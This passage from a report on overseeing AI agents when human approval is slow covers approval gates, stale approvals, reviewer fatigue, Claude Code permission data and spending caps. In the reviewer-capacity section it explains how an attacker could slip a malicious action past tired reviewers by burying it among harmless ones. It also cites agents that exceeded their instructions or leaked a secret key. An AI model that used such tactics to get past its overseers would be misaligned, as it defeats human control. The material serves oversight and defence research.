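Timeouts and stop commands had similar faults. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, an action could still take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished. LlamaIndex passed this test, and the OpenAI kit rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt, which is sensible. Khan recorded only whether each fault occurred, so the tests don't show how often the faults occur in practice.

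Joshi found the same kind of fault in Crewroom, a program Joshi had built. Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and finished. An agent that relies on such a report may repeat a completed action.

Resuming after a pause can also repeat an action. When a person approves a request, LangGraph runs the current step again from its beginning. If that step charged a customer's card before asking for approval, it could charge the card again. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

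### A gate outside the agent

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must check every tool action affecting anything outside the agent before the action runs. It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides, and permanently refuses it if that person rejects it. It also refuses repeats of completed actions and any action from a task that someone has cancelled. While SoundGate holds an action, other branches can keep reading and calculating. In the same 1,200 runs, no action got past the gate during a pause, and the check added about a millisecond to each action.

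The gate can't stop a tool that bypasses it, so Khan also used the operating system to block each tool's network access to everything except the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool fails visibly instead of acting without approval. Actions that don't use the network, such as changing a shared file, need separate restrictions. The gate also can't recall a payment it has already released.

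Khan both developed and tested the gate, so trials by other teams would be valuable. But the checks were unusually thorough. Khan compared the gate with a formal model of its rules over 12 million random operations and found no differences. Earlier checks had found two errors, one of which could have released the same action twice.

By default, SoundGate holds an unanswered request indefinitely. Developers can add a timer that rejects the request after a set period. In Khan's test, a valid approval that arrived after the timer ran out could not revive the request. If the gate stops working, the tools must not act. This may leave an agent idle all night, but that is easier to fix than an unapproved payment.

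## Approvals that arrive after the situation has changed

A gate such as SoundGate can stop an agent from acting without approval, but an approval can go out of date before the agent uses it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that handles insurance claims and may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before it sends the money, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct when the agent gave it, but using it now would bypass the senior reviewer.

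A stale approval is a permission that was right when given but is no longer right when used. The remedy is revalidation, which means checking immediately before acting that the conditions behind the approval still hold.

An approval can go stale between the time it is given and the time the agent acts on it. Security researchers call this the gap between "time of check" and "time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that check something, such as a file, and then rely on it after it has changed. They built 66 test tasks, and their three countermeasures together reduced the rate of this weakness only from 12% to 8%. There is still little research on the gap. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it.

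The gap is much longer when a person has to answer. It starts when the machine observes the situation, not when the person approves the action. Suppose a machine on Mars sends an image that takes 20 minutes to arrive, a person studies it for 30 minutes, the reply takes another 20 minutes, and the machine then waits 50 minutes for its motors to warm up. The machine acts on a two-hour-old image, although the person approved the action only 70 minutes earlier.

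### Two requests for the last credit

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, show how a correct approval can lead to overspending. A team of agents may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9:

1. Agent A asks to spend 1 credit, which would bring the total to exactly 10. The request needs a person's approval, so A waits.
2. Agent B asks to spend 1 credit. This request needs no approval, and the records still show 9 credits spent, so the payment goes ahead.
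3. The person approves A's request on the old figure of 9 credits. If A now pays, the team will have spent 11.

Three methods prevent this:

| Method | Agent B | Agent A, once approved | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the approval as it stands | Pays | Pays | 11 |
| Recheck the budget | Pays | Can't pay | 10 |
| Hold the budget | Waits, then can't pay | Pays | 10 |
| Reserve the credit | Can't pay | Pays | 10 |

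A reservation sets A's credit aside as soon as A asks. That leaves 10 − 9 − 1 = 0 for others, so B gets an immediate refusal. A hold locks the budget until the person decides about A.

Each method has a different drawback when the answer is slow. Rechecking can waste the person's effort, because the money may be gone by the time they approve. A reservation keeps the credit from being used while the person decides. If they refuse after eight hours, B has missed its chance to pay even though the credit was never spent. A hold would still let B pay then, but eight hours late. Reservations therefore work best when the person usually approves.

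Peng and Wu tested the methods on a prototype in which approvals took one second and competing requests drew on the same budgets. Rechecking prevented overspending but invalidated every pending approval. Holds and reservations kept all the approvals valid, but they slowed unrelated work. With 64 teams, 18.0% of unrelated transfers finished during the wait under rechecking, compared with 12.4% under reservations and 7.5% under holds. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to queues and database overhead in the prototype, so a better program might reduce it.

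Reservations only work for things that somebody can set aside, such as money or stock. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice whose vendor goes on a blocklist after the approval. The payer can reserve the money but not the vendor's standing, so the agent has to recheck the standing. The system in *Right to History* (2026) uses both methods. It keeps an action's cost reserved while a person decides, and reruns all the other checks if the approval arrives late.

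### Why a fixed lifetime works badly

A simpler rule would make every approval expire after the same time, such as ten minutes. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) provides evidence against relying on an approval's age alone. The study used five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running: a wireless sensor network, a tuner for edge and cloud computing, an online marketplace that repairs itself, an object detector and a dispatcher of computing jobs.

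The researchers recorded each system's behaviour and used a fixed rule to judge whether each action it proposed was acceptable in the situation at that step. In the sensor network, for example, the network could lose no more than 10% of its messages. They then applied the rule to the same action in the situations recorded one to ten steps later and counted how often the verdict changed.

After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases for the job dispatcher and 48.4% for the sensor network, with the other systems in between. These figures include actions that had become acceptable, which are missed opportunities rather than dangers. Eight steps also represent a different length of time in each simulation.

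The rates also grew differently. In the sensor network, the rate was already near 48% after one step and hardly rose afterwards, while in the marketplace it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. If verdicts expired after four steps, many outdated ones would therefore still get through in the sensor network, while the job dispatcher would discard verdicts that were nearly all still right.

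Shraga and colleagues' freshness check estimates a separate lifetime for each approval:

estimated lifetime in steps = distance from the limit ÷ average recent change per step

Suppose the sensor network is losing 6% of its messages, and this rate has been changing by half a percentage point per step. The rate is 4 points from the 10% limit, so the approval should stay valid for 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 steps. At a 9% loss rate, it should stay valid for only 2 steps. If the approval is older than its estimated lifetime, the system uses a fallback action instead.

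The check greatly reduced the share of correct approvals that had expired by the time the system used them, eight steps later:

| Simulated system | Expired without the check | Expired with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Edge and cloud computing | 24.7% | 0% |
| Online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detector | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job dispatcher | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A check could achieve such low rates by refusing almost everything, so it matters how much its refusals reduce performance. The researchers measured this only in the sensor network, where the average score was −960 both with and without the check, and −1,200 with a fixed deadline. This is a harsh test of a deadline, because every approval was eight steps old and the deadline presumably refused them all. In practice, approvals vary in age, and a deadline would let the younger ones through.

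The check also relies on the average recent change, so a sudden jump can make an approval invalid before its estimated lifetime ends. It needs a number whose distance from a limit can be measured, so it can't tell when a vendor will be added to a blocklist. In the main test, every approval was correct at the start. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models acted as approvers, and 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of those may have been unacceptable from the start. The researchers have not yet tried the freshness check on the models' approvals.

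### A permission nobody had withdrawn

An approval can also become stale because another agent has done some work in the meantime. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, demonstrated this in November 2026 with DSH, a prototype in which AI agents ask for approval before they write to protected files:

1. One agent session read a file, which we can call revision 7, and asked for approval to change it.
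2. While that request was waiting, another session got its own approval and saved revision 8.
3. The first session's approval then came through. DSH confirmed who was asking, which file and operation the permission covered, and that nobody had withdrawn it. Then it wrote the first session's version over revision 8.

DSH checked whether the session could write to the file, but not whether the file had changed since the session read it. A command to withdraw permissions would not have helped, because nobody had a reason to use it. The second session may not have known about the first one's request.

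Only one of the eight live trials reached this situation, so it shows that the overwrite can happen but not how often. The researchers then tested a version that compares revision numbers on 300 constructed cases. It blocked all 160 writes that would have replaced newer work and carried out all 140 valid ones, while the original method carried out all 300. They also note that a timeout can't replace the comparison, because a short one would reject approvals from people who reviewed carefully and a long one would leave time for another edit.

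### Checking and acting in one step

Comparing the revisions is not enough if another session can save the file between the comparison and the write. Suppose the first session's program confirms that the file is still at revision 7, and the other session then saves revision 8. When the program writes its own version, it overwrites the newer work.

The check and the write therefore have to be one indivisible ("atomic") step. The program can lock the file before it checks and unlock it after it writes, or it can send a single instruction to write only if the file is still at revision 7. The same kind of gap stopped Remote Agent on Deep Space 1.

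When the machine is far away, it also has to do the recheck itself. If people on Earth made the final check of a Mars rover's surroundings, their answer would again be out of date when it arrived, so they have to tell the rover beforehand what to check.

A single step is often impossible when the action takes place in someone else's system. A shop's agent can't lock a bank's records while it sends a payment. Peng and Wu suggest that the agent first reserve the money, then send the payment with a unique identifier so that the bank can recognise a repeated request. The agent should release the reservation only after confirming whether the payment went through. Conditions can still change after the agent sends the payment and before the bank completes it, so the agent may have to correct the result afterwards.

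### A procedure for late approvals

These cases suggest six steps for using an approval that may arrive late:

1. Bind the approval to the exact action, including the amount, the recipient and any other details that matter. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the whole request and resumes it with the same details after approval. This prevents the agent from changing the action, but the surrounding conditions can still change.
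2. Record the conditions behind the decision. For the insurance claim, these would include the estimate, the $5,000 rule and the approver's authority.
3. Set an expiry time based on how fast those conditions usually change. The expiry also gives some protection against changes that nobody thought to list.
4. Recheck the conditions in the same indivisible step as the action. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, recommends confirming that the item and the rules are unchanged, that the approver still has authority, that the approval is unused, and that it covers this action.
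5. Use the approval once. The system of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues marks an approval as used before the action begins, so an agent that crashes and restarts can't pay twice on the same permission. The agent first has to find out whether the payment went through, and ask again only if it didn't.
6. Ask again if something material has changed, and tell the person what it was.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. If every change counts, an agent may have to repeat its request because somebody corrected a customer's phone number. In a test by Bhadane and colleagues, 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each of five approvals. A system that reacted to any change in the case made 74 new decisions and unnecessarily cancelled all five approvals. A system that watched only the listed conditions made no new decisions and cancelled no approvals.

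A short list has the opposite danger, because it may leave out a condition that matters. The system will then keep using a stale approval and report that everything is in order. Koch's rule is to recheck more widely when nobody can be sure the list is complete. This is sensible for irreversible actions, where a missed condition does more harm than an extra question.

Rechecking can also create much more work for people. Bhadane and colleagues compared their system with one that never rechecked, using 42 cases they had written themselves. Fifteen approvals became invalid after the system had issued them. Their system caught all 15, stopping 14 actions and compensating for one that was already under way. But it sent 14 of the 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the other system. This increase is a risk when oversight is slow, because extra questions can lengthen the queue and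 delay later approvals. The cases don't show how often approvals go stale in real work.

### When no approval lasts long enough

If conditions change quickly, an agent that follows all six steps may never hold a valid approval. Suppose material changes happen at random, c times an hour on average, and an approval is d hours old when the agent can use it. Then:

chance that the approval is still valid = e^(−c × d)

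If a material change happens every two hours on average, c is 0.5. An approval that takes half an hour to arrive has a 78% chance of still being valid. If it takes eight hours, the chance is e^(−4), or 1.8%. An agent that asked again after each stale approval would need about 55 attempts on average, or about 18 days at eight hours per attempt.

The agent can shorten this time by sending a new question as soon as something changes, instead of waiting for an answer it can no longer use. It then needs eight consecutive hours without a change. If c is the average rate of changes and d is the delay, the average time until such a period ends is (e^(c × d) − 1) ÷ c, which is about 4.5 days here. This is much faster but still too slow for most work.

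The cause of the delay also matters. If the eight hours pass because the owner is asleep, the agent can keep updating the open request so the owner sees the current facts in the morning. The approval can then go stale only if something changes between the owner reading the request and the agent acting on the answer. If the delay comes from signal travel time, an update takes as long to arrive as the original question did.

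### Approving conditions instead of a single case

A person can make an approval last longer by stating the conditions under which it applies. "Pay this claim of $4,800" no longer applies if the estimate rises to $4,850, but "Pay this claim at the final estimate, provided that it stays below $5,000 and no new damage report arrives" still does. Bhadane and colleagues' system unnecessarily held an action in a case like this, where an amount changed but stayed within the same authority limit.

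Suppose the stated conditions cover nine out of ten of the changes in the earlier example. The rate of changes that matter drops from 0.5 to 0.05 an hour, and the chance that an eight-hour-old approval still applies rises from 1.8% to 67%. The response delay is the same, but the person has already answered most of the questions the changes would have raised.

The OSIRIS-REx team's "GO" allowed the spacecraft to touch the asteroid Bennu only if it passed its own last hazard check. The team could approve the descent hours in advance because they had also decided what would cancel it.

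Conditional approval is harder for the person giving it, who has to imagine what might change instead of judging the case in front of them. It also depends on what the machine can measure. If a sensor is faulty, the machine may treat the conditions as met when they aren't. STEREO-B probably tried to correct a spin that existed only in a sensor's readings. A person looking at the same evidence might have noticed that something was wrong.

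People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) reports a study in which 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. This second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later.

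The group with rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for the group that judged every action. "Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in the rules group. Participants had approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. The study doesn't explain why people with rules approved more.

Yan's participants answered immediately, and their rules covered whole categories without conditions such as a maximum price. The study is therefore weak evidence against conditional approval of a particular action, but it does show a practical problem for slow oversight. An "ask" rule doesn't reduce the response delay, so an overseer who chooses it for nearly everything will still answer questions late.

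A conditional approval should also be narrower than a standing permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. The agent can keep that permission while its approval for one particular order lapses because the facts behind the order have changed. (Standing limits are the subject of a later section.)

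Approving the exact action is better when the action is irreversible, the relevant facts change slowly, and the person may notice something that nobody thought to write down. Conditional approval is better when the facts change several times during one response delay and the agent can measure them reliably. If the facts change that fast and the agent can't measure them reliably, neither kind of approval helps much, and the agent should skip the action or move to a safe state.

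## What people can judge from late and partial reports

People need to understand the situation to set good conditions for an approval, and a late report makes that harder. For example, an agent moving a shop's website to a new hosting company overnight might ask the owner at 2 a.m. for permission to cancel the contract with the old company, and the owner might not read the question until 7 a.m.

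The question describes the website as it was five hours earlier, so the owner doesn't know its current state. Some options may also no longer be available. If the old company deleted its backup at 4 a.m., the owner can't go back to the old site even by keeping the contract. The owner also doesn't know why the agent chose the new company, or which problems it noticed and dismissed. Someone who had watched all night would know most of this.

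### Crews and controllers under delay

NASA has studied the same difficulty in astronauts and their ground controllers. In its Autonomous Mission Operations tests, crews in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat did routine work and dealt with equipment failures and medical emergencies. They worked under communication delays representing the Moon (1.2 to 5 seconds), a nearby asteroid (50 seconds) and Mars (300 seconds). Workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the ground team.

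The team also ran the scenarios with text messaging, displays for following procedures and better alarm tools, which reduced workload on both sides. As the delay grew from 50 to 300 seconds, the crew's workload rose with the ordinary tools but stayed level or fell with the new ones. Because the crews got all the new tools together, the tests can't show how much text messaging alone helped.

On the International Space Station, 3 astronauts and 18 support staff carried out six tasks with normal communication and four with a one-way delay of 50 seconds. Stress and frustration were higher with the delay, and communication and morale were worse. Four delayed tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely, but *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* cites a second study that also found harm from delays of 50 seconds or more.

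Longer delays can prevent people from finishing most of their joint work. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) tested mission controllers during a 21-day simulated mission. They completed all of their tasks when communication was in real time but only 16.7% when it had a 20-minute one-way delay. With that delay, a message and its reply took at least 40 minutes, so the controllers may have run out of time rather than judged badly.

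NASA (2022) summarises earlier research on the problems caused by delayed communication between crew and ground. Messages overlapped or arrived out of order, and the two sides' understanding of a fast-changing situation could quickly diverge. Teams took significantly longer to repair failures. At delays of 300 seconds or more, crews performed about as well as they did with no communication.

Messages that arrive out of order can be dangerous even when each one is correct. Suppose the delay is five minutes each way. At 12:00 a crew asks whether to close valve A, and at 12:08 it asks whether to open valve B instead. At 12:10 the reply "Yes, go ahead" arrives. It answers the first question, but the crew could easily take it as an answer to the second. Each reply should therefore state which question it answers and the time of the information it is based on. Replies are easier to match to questions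 in text than in speech, because people can reread the messages and put them in order.

Even clear advice may be out of date when it arrives, and controllers seem to allow for this. Karasinski (2025) describes simulated spacewalks in which the support team took a more "measured" approach when delays were long, because it knew it had little influence over the astronauts.

*The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA’s Human-Systems Operations* found few studies of delays like those to the Moon, or of how people solve problems at the longest Mars delays. In the Mars-500 simulation, the crew responded well to having more freedom, but a communication delay was introduced with it, so the effect of the freedom alone is unclear.

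The bigger problem in applying these studies to software is that the crews were trained people. An astronaut who hears nothing from Earth can notice a danger that no procedure covers and understand what is at stake. The studies are good evidence of how delay affects people on the ground, but they don't show that an AI agent could safely have as much freedom as a crew.

### Why monitors are slow to take over

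An overseer who has to take over from a machine needs practice at the task and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and automation reduces both. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

In a 2014 driving simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues measured how well drivers took over from a car that had been driving itself. The car returned control either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about a kilometre in that time. Drivers watched the road more steadily when they could predict the handover.

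The drivers already had the road in front of them. Someone who wakes up to a report from a software agent first has to find out what the task was and what has happened, which probably takes much longer. No published experiment appears to have measured how long this takes for people who supervise software agents.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Most users of Claude Code supervise it closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn, meaning the time Claude works before it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though it later fell somewhat. If each action takes five seconds, Claude can take 9 actions in 45 seconds and 540 in 45 minutes. These turn lengths don't include the time Claude then waits for an answer, so they don't measure the response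 delay.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. During a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

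The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% is so low that moderately careful users would also miss many dangerous commands. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, so it isn't reliable enough to replace careful review either.

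Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, but the rate suggests people engage more with a whole plan than with its separate commands. Reviewing plans also suits slow oversight because one answer covers many actions.

### A model of reviewer capacity

If people get worse at reviewing as requests add up, asking them about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a model in which an automatic guard decides which of an agent's actions to send to a person. The chance that the person judges request number n correctly is:

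reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%.

Suppose an agent collects 100 requests overnight, six of them dangerous and spread evenly through the list. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has an average reliability of about 56% over the whole list, and so catches 3.3 of the six on average. If a guard sends only 25 requests and five of the dangerous ones are among them, the reviewer catches all five. If only three are among them, sending all 100 is slightly better. Sending fewer requests is therefore safer only if the guard is good at choosing which ones to send.

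Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to make mistakes.

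These results come from a model in which Turan assumed how reviewers tire rather than measuring it, and the finding that too much review reduces safety follows from that assumption. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that detection falls as requests add up. But its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. The model is a good reason to limit the number of requests, but it can't be used to work out what the limit should be.

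### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to pursue their own goal while checking an agent that produces more text than they can read. They start to approve by habit, and because the agent does the work, they lose the skill and background knowledge they need to spot a mistake.

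Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as signs of success and train models on them, tired reviewers will reward reports that are confident and easy to skim. Models will then produce more such reports, which make careless approval more likely. This argument is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

The strongest counterevidence is Anthropic's data on experienced Claude Code users. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

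This reading is reasonable, but counting interruptions doesn't show whether users stopped the right actions. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The reading is also weaker for slow oversight, because people can only interrupt an agent while they are watching it. Someone who lets an agent run overnight gives up both step-by-step approval and the chance to interrupt.

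Agents can make up for part of this by stopping on their own to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But when the user is away, each question starts a wait, so the agent has to phrase it so the user can answer in one reply.

### What a useful late report contains

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes a proposed format called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It combines a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and signs of whether it followed the rules. These explain what the agent did, but a person who answers late also needs to know what they can still change. For the website example, a report could contain:

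| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision needed | May I cancel the old hosting contract? |
| Deadline and default | The contract renews at noon. If you don't answer, I will leave it in place. |
| Current state, with its time | At 6:55 a.m. the new site was working and had taken 14 orders. |
| Options closed or about to close | The old company deleted its backup at 4 a.m., so you can't go back to the old site. You can still cancel the contract until noon. |
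| Reasons for earlier choices | I chose the new company for its price. I rejected a faster one that cost twice as much. |
| What the agent has not checked | I have not tested refunds on the new site. |
| Evidence | Test results and a log of every action |

The agent should keep the report up to date while it waits, so that the owner doesn't have to piece together five hours of messages. It should put the decision at the top, because a tired reader may not reach the end.

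The log is there because an agent's own account can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match what led to its answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. A busy owner won't do this for every report, but another program or a second person could check a sample.

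### Measuring whether review works

An approval button doesn't show that anyone is reviewing requests. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a system by its approval records instead of its settings. The system has real human approval if reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them, but if they accept everything by reflex, a bank should classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

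Several measures can help, and each can mislead:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection and edit rates | Rates near zero may mean reflexive approval | Good proposals also lead to few rejections |
| Detection of planted errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones |
| Review time | Shorter reviews of harder tasks suggest fading attention | A long review may just mean that the person was distracted |
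| Time to competent control | How long a person needs before giving correct instructions | It is hard to measure outside a drill |
| Actions taken meanwhile | How much the agent did before the person had control | It counts actions without weighing their harm |

Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them is the most direct test of their judgement, and it can be harmless. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the request, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. The test needs enough errors to be informative. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

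The planted errors should also be clear-cut. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. One considered 87 safe and another only 45. If reviewers disagree about whether an action is safe, approving it isn't evidence of inattention.

Planted errors test only whether people notice a problem, but a drill can measure whether they can take over. Suppose an overseer opens a report at 7:00 and sends the right instruction at 7:12. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 144 actions in those 12 minutes. If it pauses when the overseer opens the report, it takes none, and the overseer has time to understand the situation.

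Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data to judge staff. People may also game the measure, for example by rejecting a few harmless requests to look attentive. The results are more useful for changing the system than for blaming reviewers. If people keep missing planted errors, the organisation can send them fewer requests, give them breaks or stop relying on them as the fallback. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person to take over.

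### The Singapore Consensus and Article 14

Besides human approval at chosen points, Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring agents live, reviewing their actions in batches, and using other AI systems to help oversee them. Organisations should relax approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable. People should also be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's work at any time, through controls that the agent can't tamper with.

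These are recommendations, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
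- remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so a coding agent is not high-risk merely because it works unattended.

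These requirements do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline last updated in October 2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum response delay. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider would have to show that people can oversee the system effectively despite the expected delay. A stop button is weak evidence of this if the only person who can press it is asleep for eight hours. The provider would have a better case if the system moved to a safe state automatically when nobody was available.

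## Limiting what an agent can do before anyone answers

A stop button helps only when somebody is there to press it, so people also need limits that work while they are away. A simple formula shows what those limits have to achieve:

possible harm before anyone intervenes ≤ action rate × time to notice and respond × largest harm per action

The time in this formula can be much longer than the response delay. An agent that doesn't recognise its own mistake won't alert its overseer by asking a question, so the time also includes how long it takes somebody to discover the problem.

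Suppose a shop's agent orders stock overnight. It can place up to 10 orders an hour, each worth up to $200, and the owner checks after 8 hours. The agent could buy 10 × 8 × $200 = $16,000 of unwanted stock.

| Change | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| None | $16,000 |
| The owner checks after 4 hours | $8,000 |
| No order may exceed $50 | $4,000 |
| The agent's permission ends after 2 hours | $4,000 |
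| Total spending may not exceed $1,000 | $1,000 |

The $1,000 cap on total spending helps far more than halving the owner's response time. The agent takes half an hour to reach the cap, so a faster response helps only if it comes before then. But the cap would also stop an agent with $3,000 of sensible orders after it had placed a third of them.

The formula is reliable only if its figure for the largest harm per action is accurate. If the agent can delete the shop's only copy of its customer records, one action can ruin the business, even if the agent works slowly and the owner answers quickly.

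Harm can also compound. Suppose the agent bases its forecasts on its own earlier mistakes, so that each error does 10% more harm than the one before. Fifty errors together then do about 1,164 times as much harm as the first, compared with 50 times if every error did the same harm. Some harm continues after the agent stops, as when it has published a password that other people can use.

### Restricted access

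The most direct way to limit harm is to withhold dangerous actions from the agent. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that may read its user's email but not send any. Such a restriction works when nobody is available to answer. It also works when the agent's judgement is poor, provided that a separate program enforces it.

Restricted access can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a computer failure. It reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, then sends a summary of them to the staff's chat channel. Each step is a normal part of the job, but together they can reveal the key.

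Their system, Cordon, deals with this by holding back every message, payment or other outward action until the agent has finished the task, then checking the task as a whole. In 45 test tasks that each led to a violation, Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm left the system, while existing kinds of defence stopped 14. The researchers chose the tasks and built their own versions of those defences, so the gap may differ in ordinary use.

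Holding back outward actions works well when oversight is slow, because the owner can review them together in the morning instead of answering questions all night. It doesn't suit tasks where a later step depends on an outside reply, such as negotiating with a supplier.

A simpler rule also takes earlier steps into account. Once an agent has read any data, it must ask before doing anything that could send data to a destination not on an approved list. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied this rule to recordings of agents under attack. In all 29 successful attacks that could be linked to a particular action, the rule would have held that action for approval. A rule based only on whether an action reads or writes would have done so in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. But all 11 extra catches came from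 treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

### Caps on spending and speed

A spending cap limits the damage from many small mistakes, but how well it does so depends on when it resets and whether sub-agents share it. If the shop's $1,000 cap resets at midnight, an agent working from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. can spend $2,000 in one night. If nobody looks at the orders for 30 days, it can spend $30,000. An agent that starts ten sub-agents, each with its own cap, can spend ten times as much.

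A spending cap also doesn't limit harm that involves no spending, such as an email that reveals a customer's medical details. A cap on the number of actions would cover emails too, but a harmless message and a disastrous one would count equally toward it.

Slowing the agent down gives people more time to respond, though it doesn't limit the total loss. Cutting the shop's agent from ten orders an hour to two reduces the possible loss over 8 hours to $3,200, the same as if the owner had kept the original rate and checked after 1.6 hours. For an owner who wants to sleep, slowing the agent is easier than checking sooner.

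### Staged release

An agent that has to email 10,000 customers can write to 10 of them first and wait for somebody to check the result, so that a mistake that appears in every message reaches only 10 people. It can then continue with 100, 1,000 and finally the rest, waiting for a check between stages. If each of the three waits lasts eight hours, the task takes an extra day.

Small stages often miss rare faults. If 1% of messages contain a serious error, there is a 90% chance that a batch of 10 contains none and a 37% chance that a batch of 100 contains none. Staged release also misses harm that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts.

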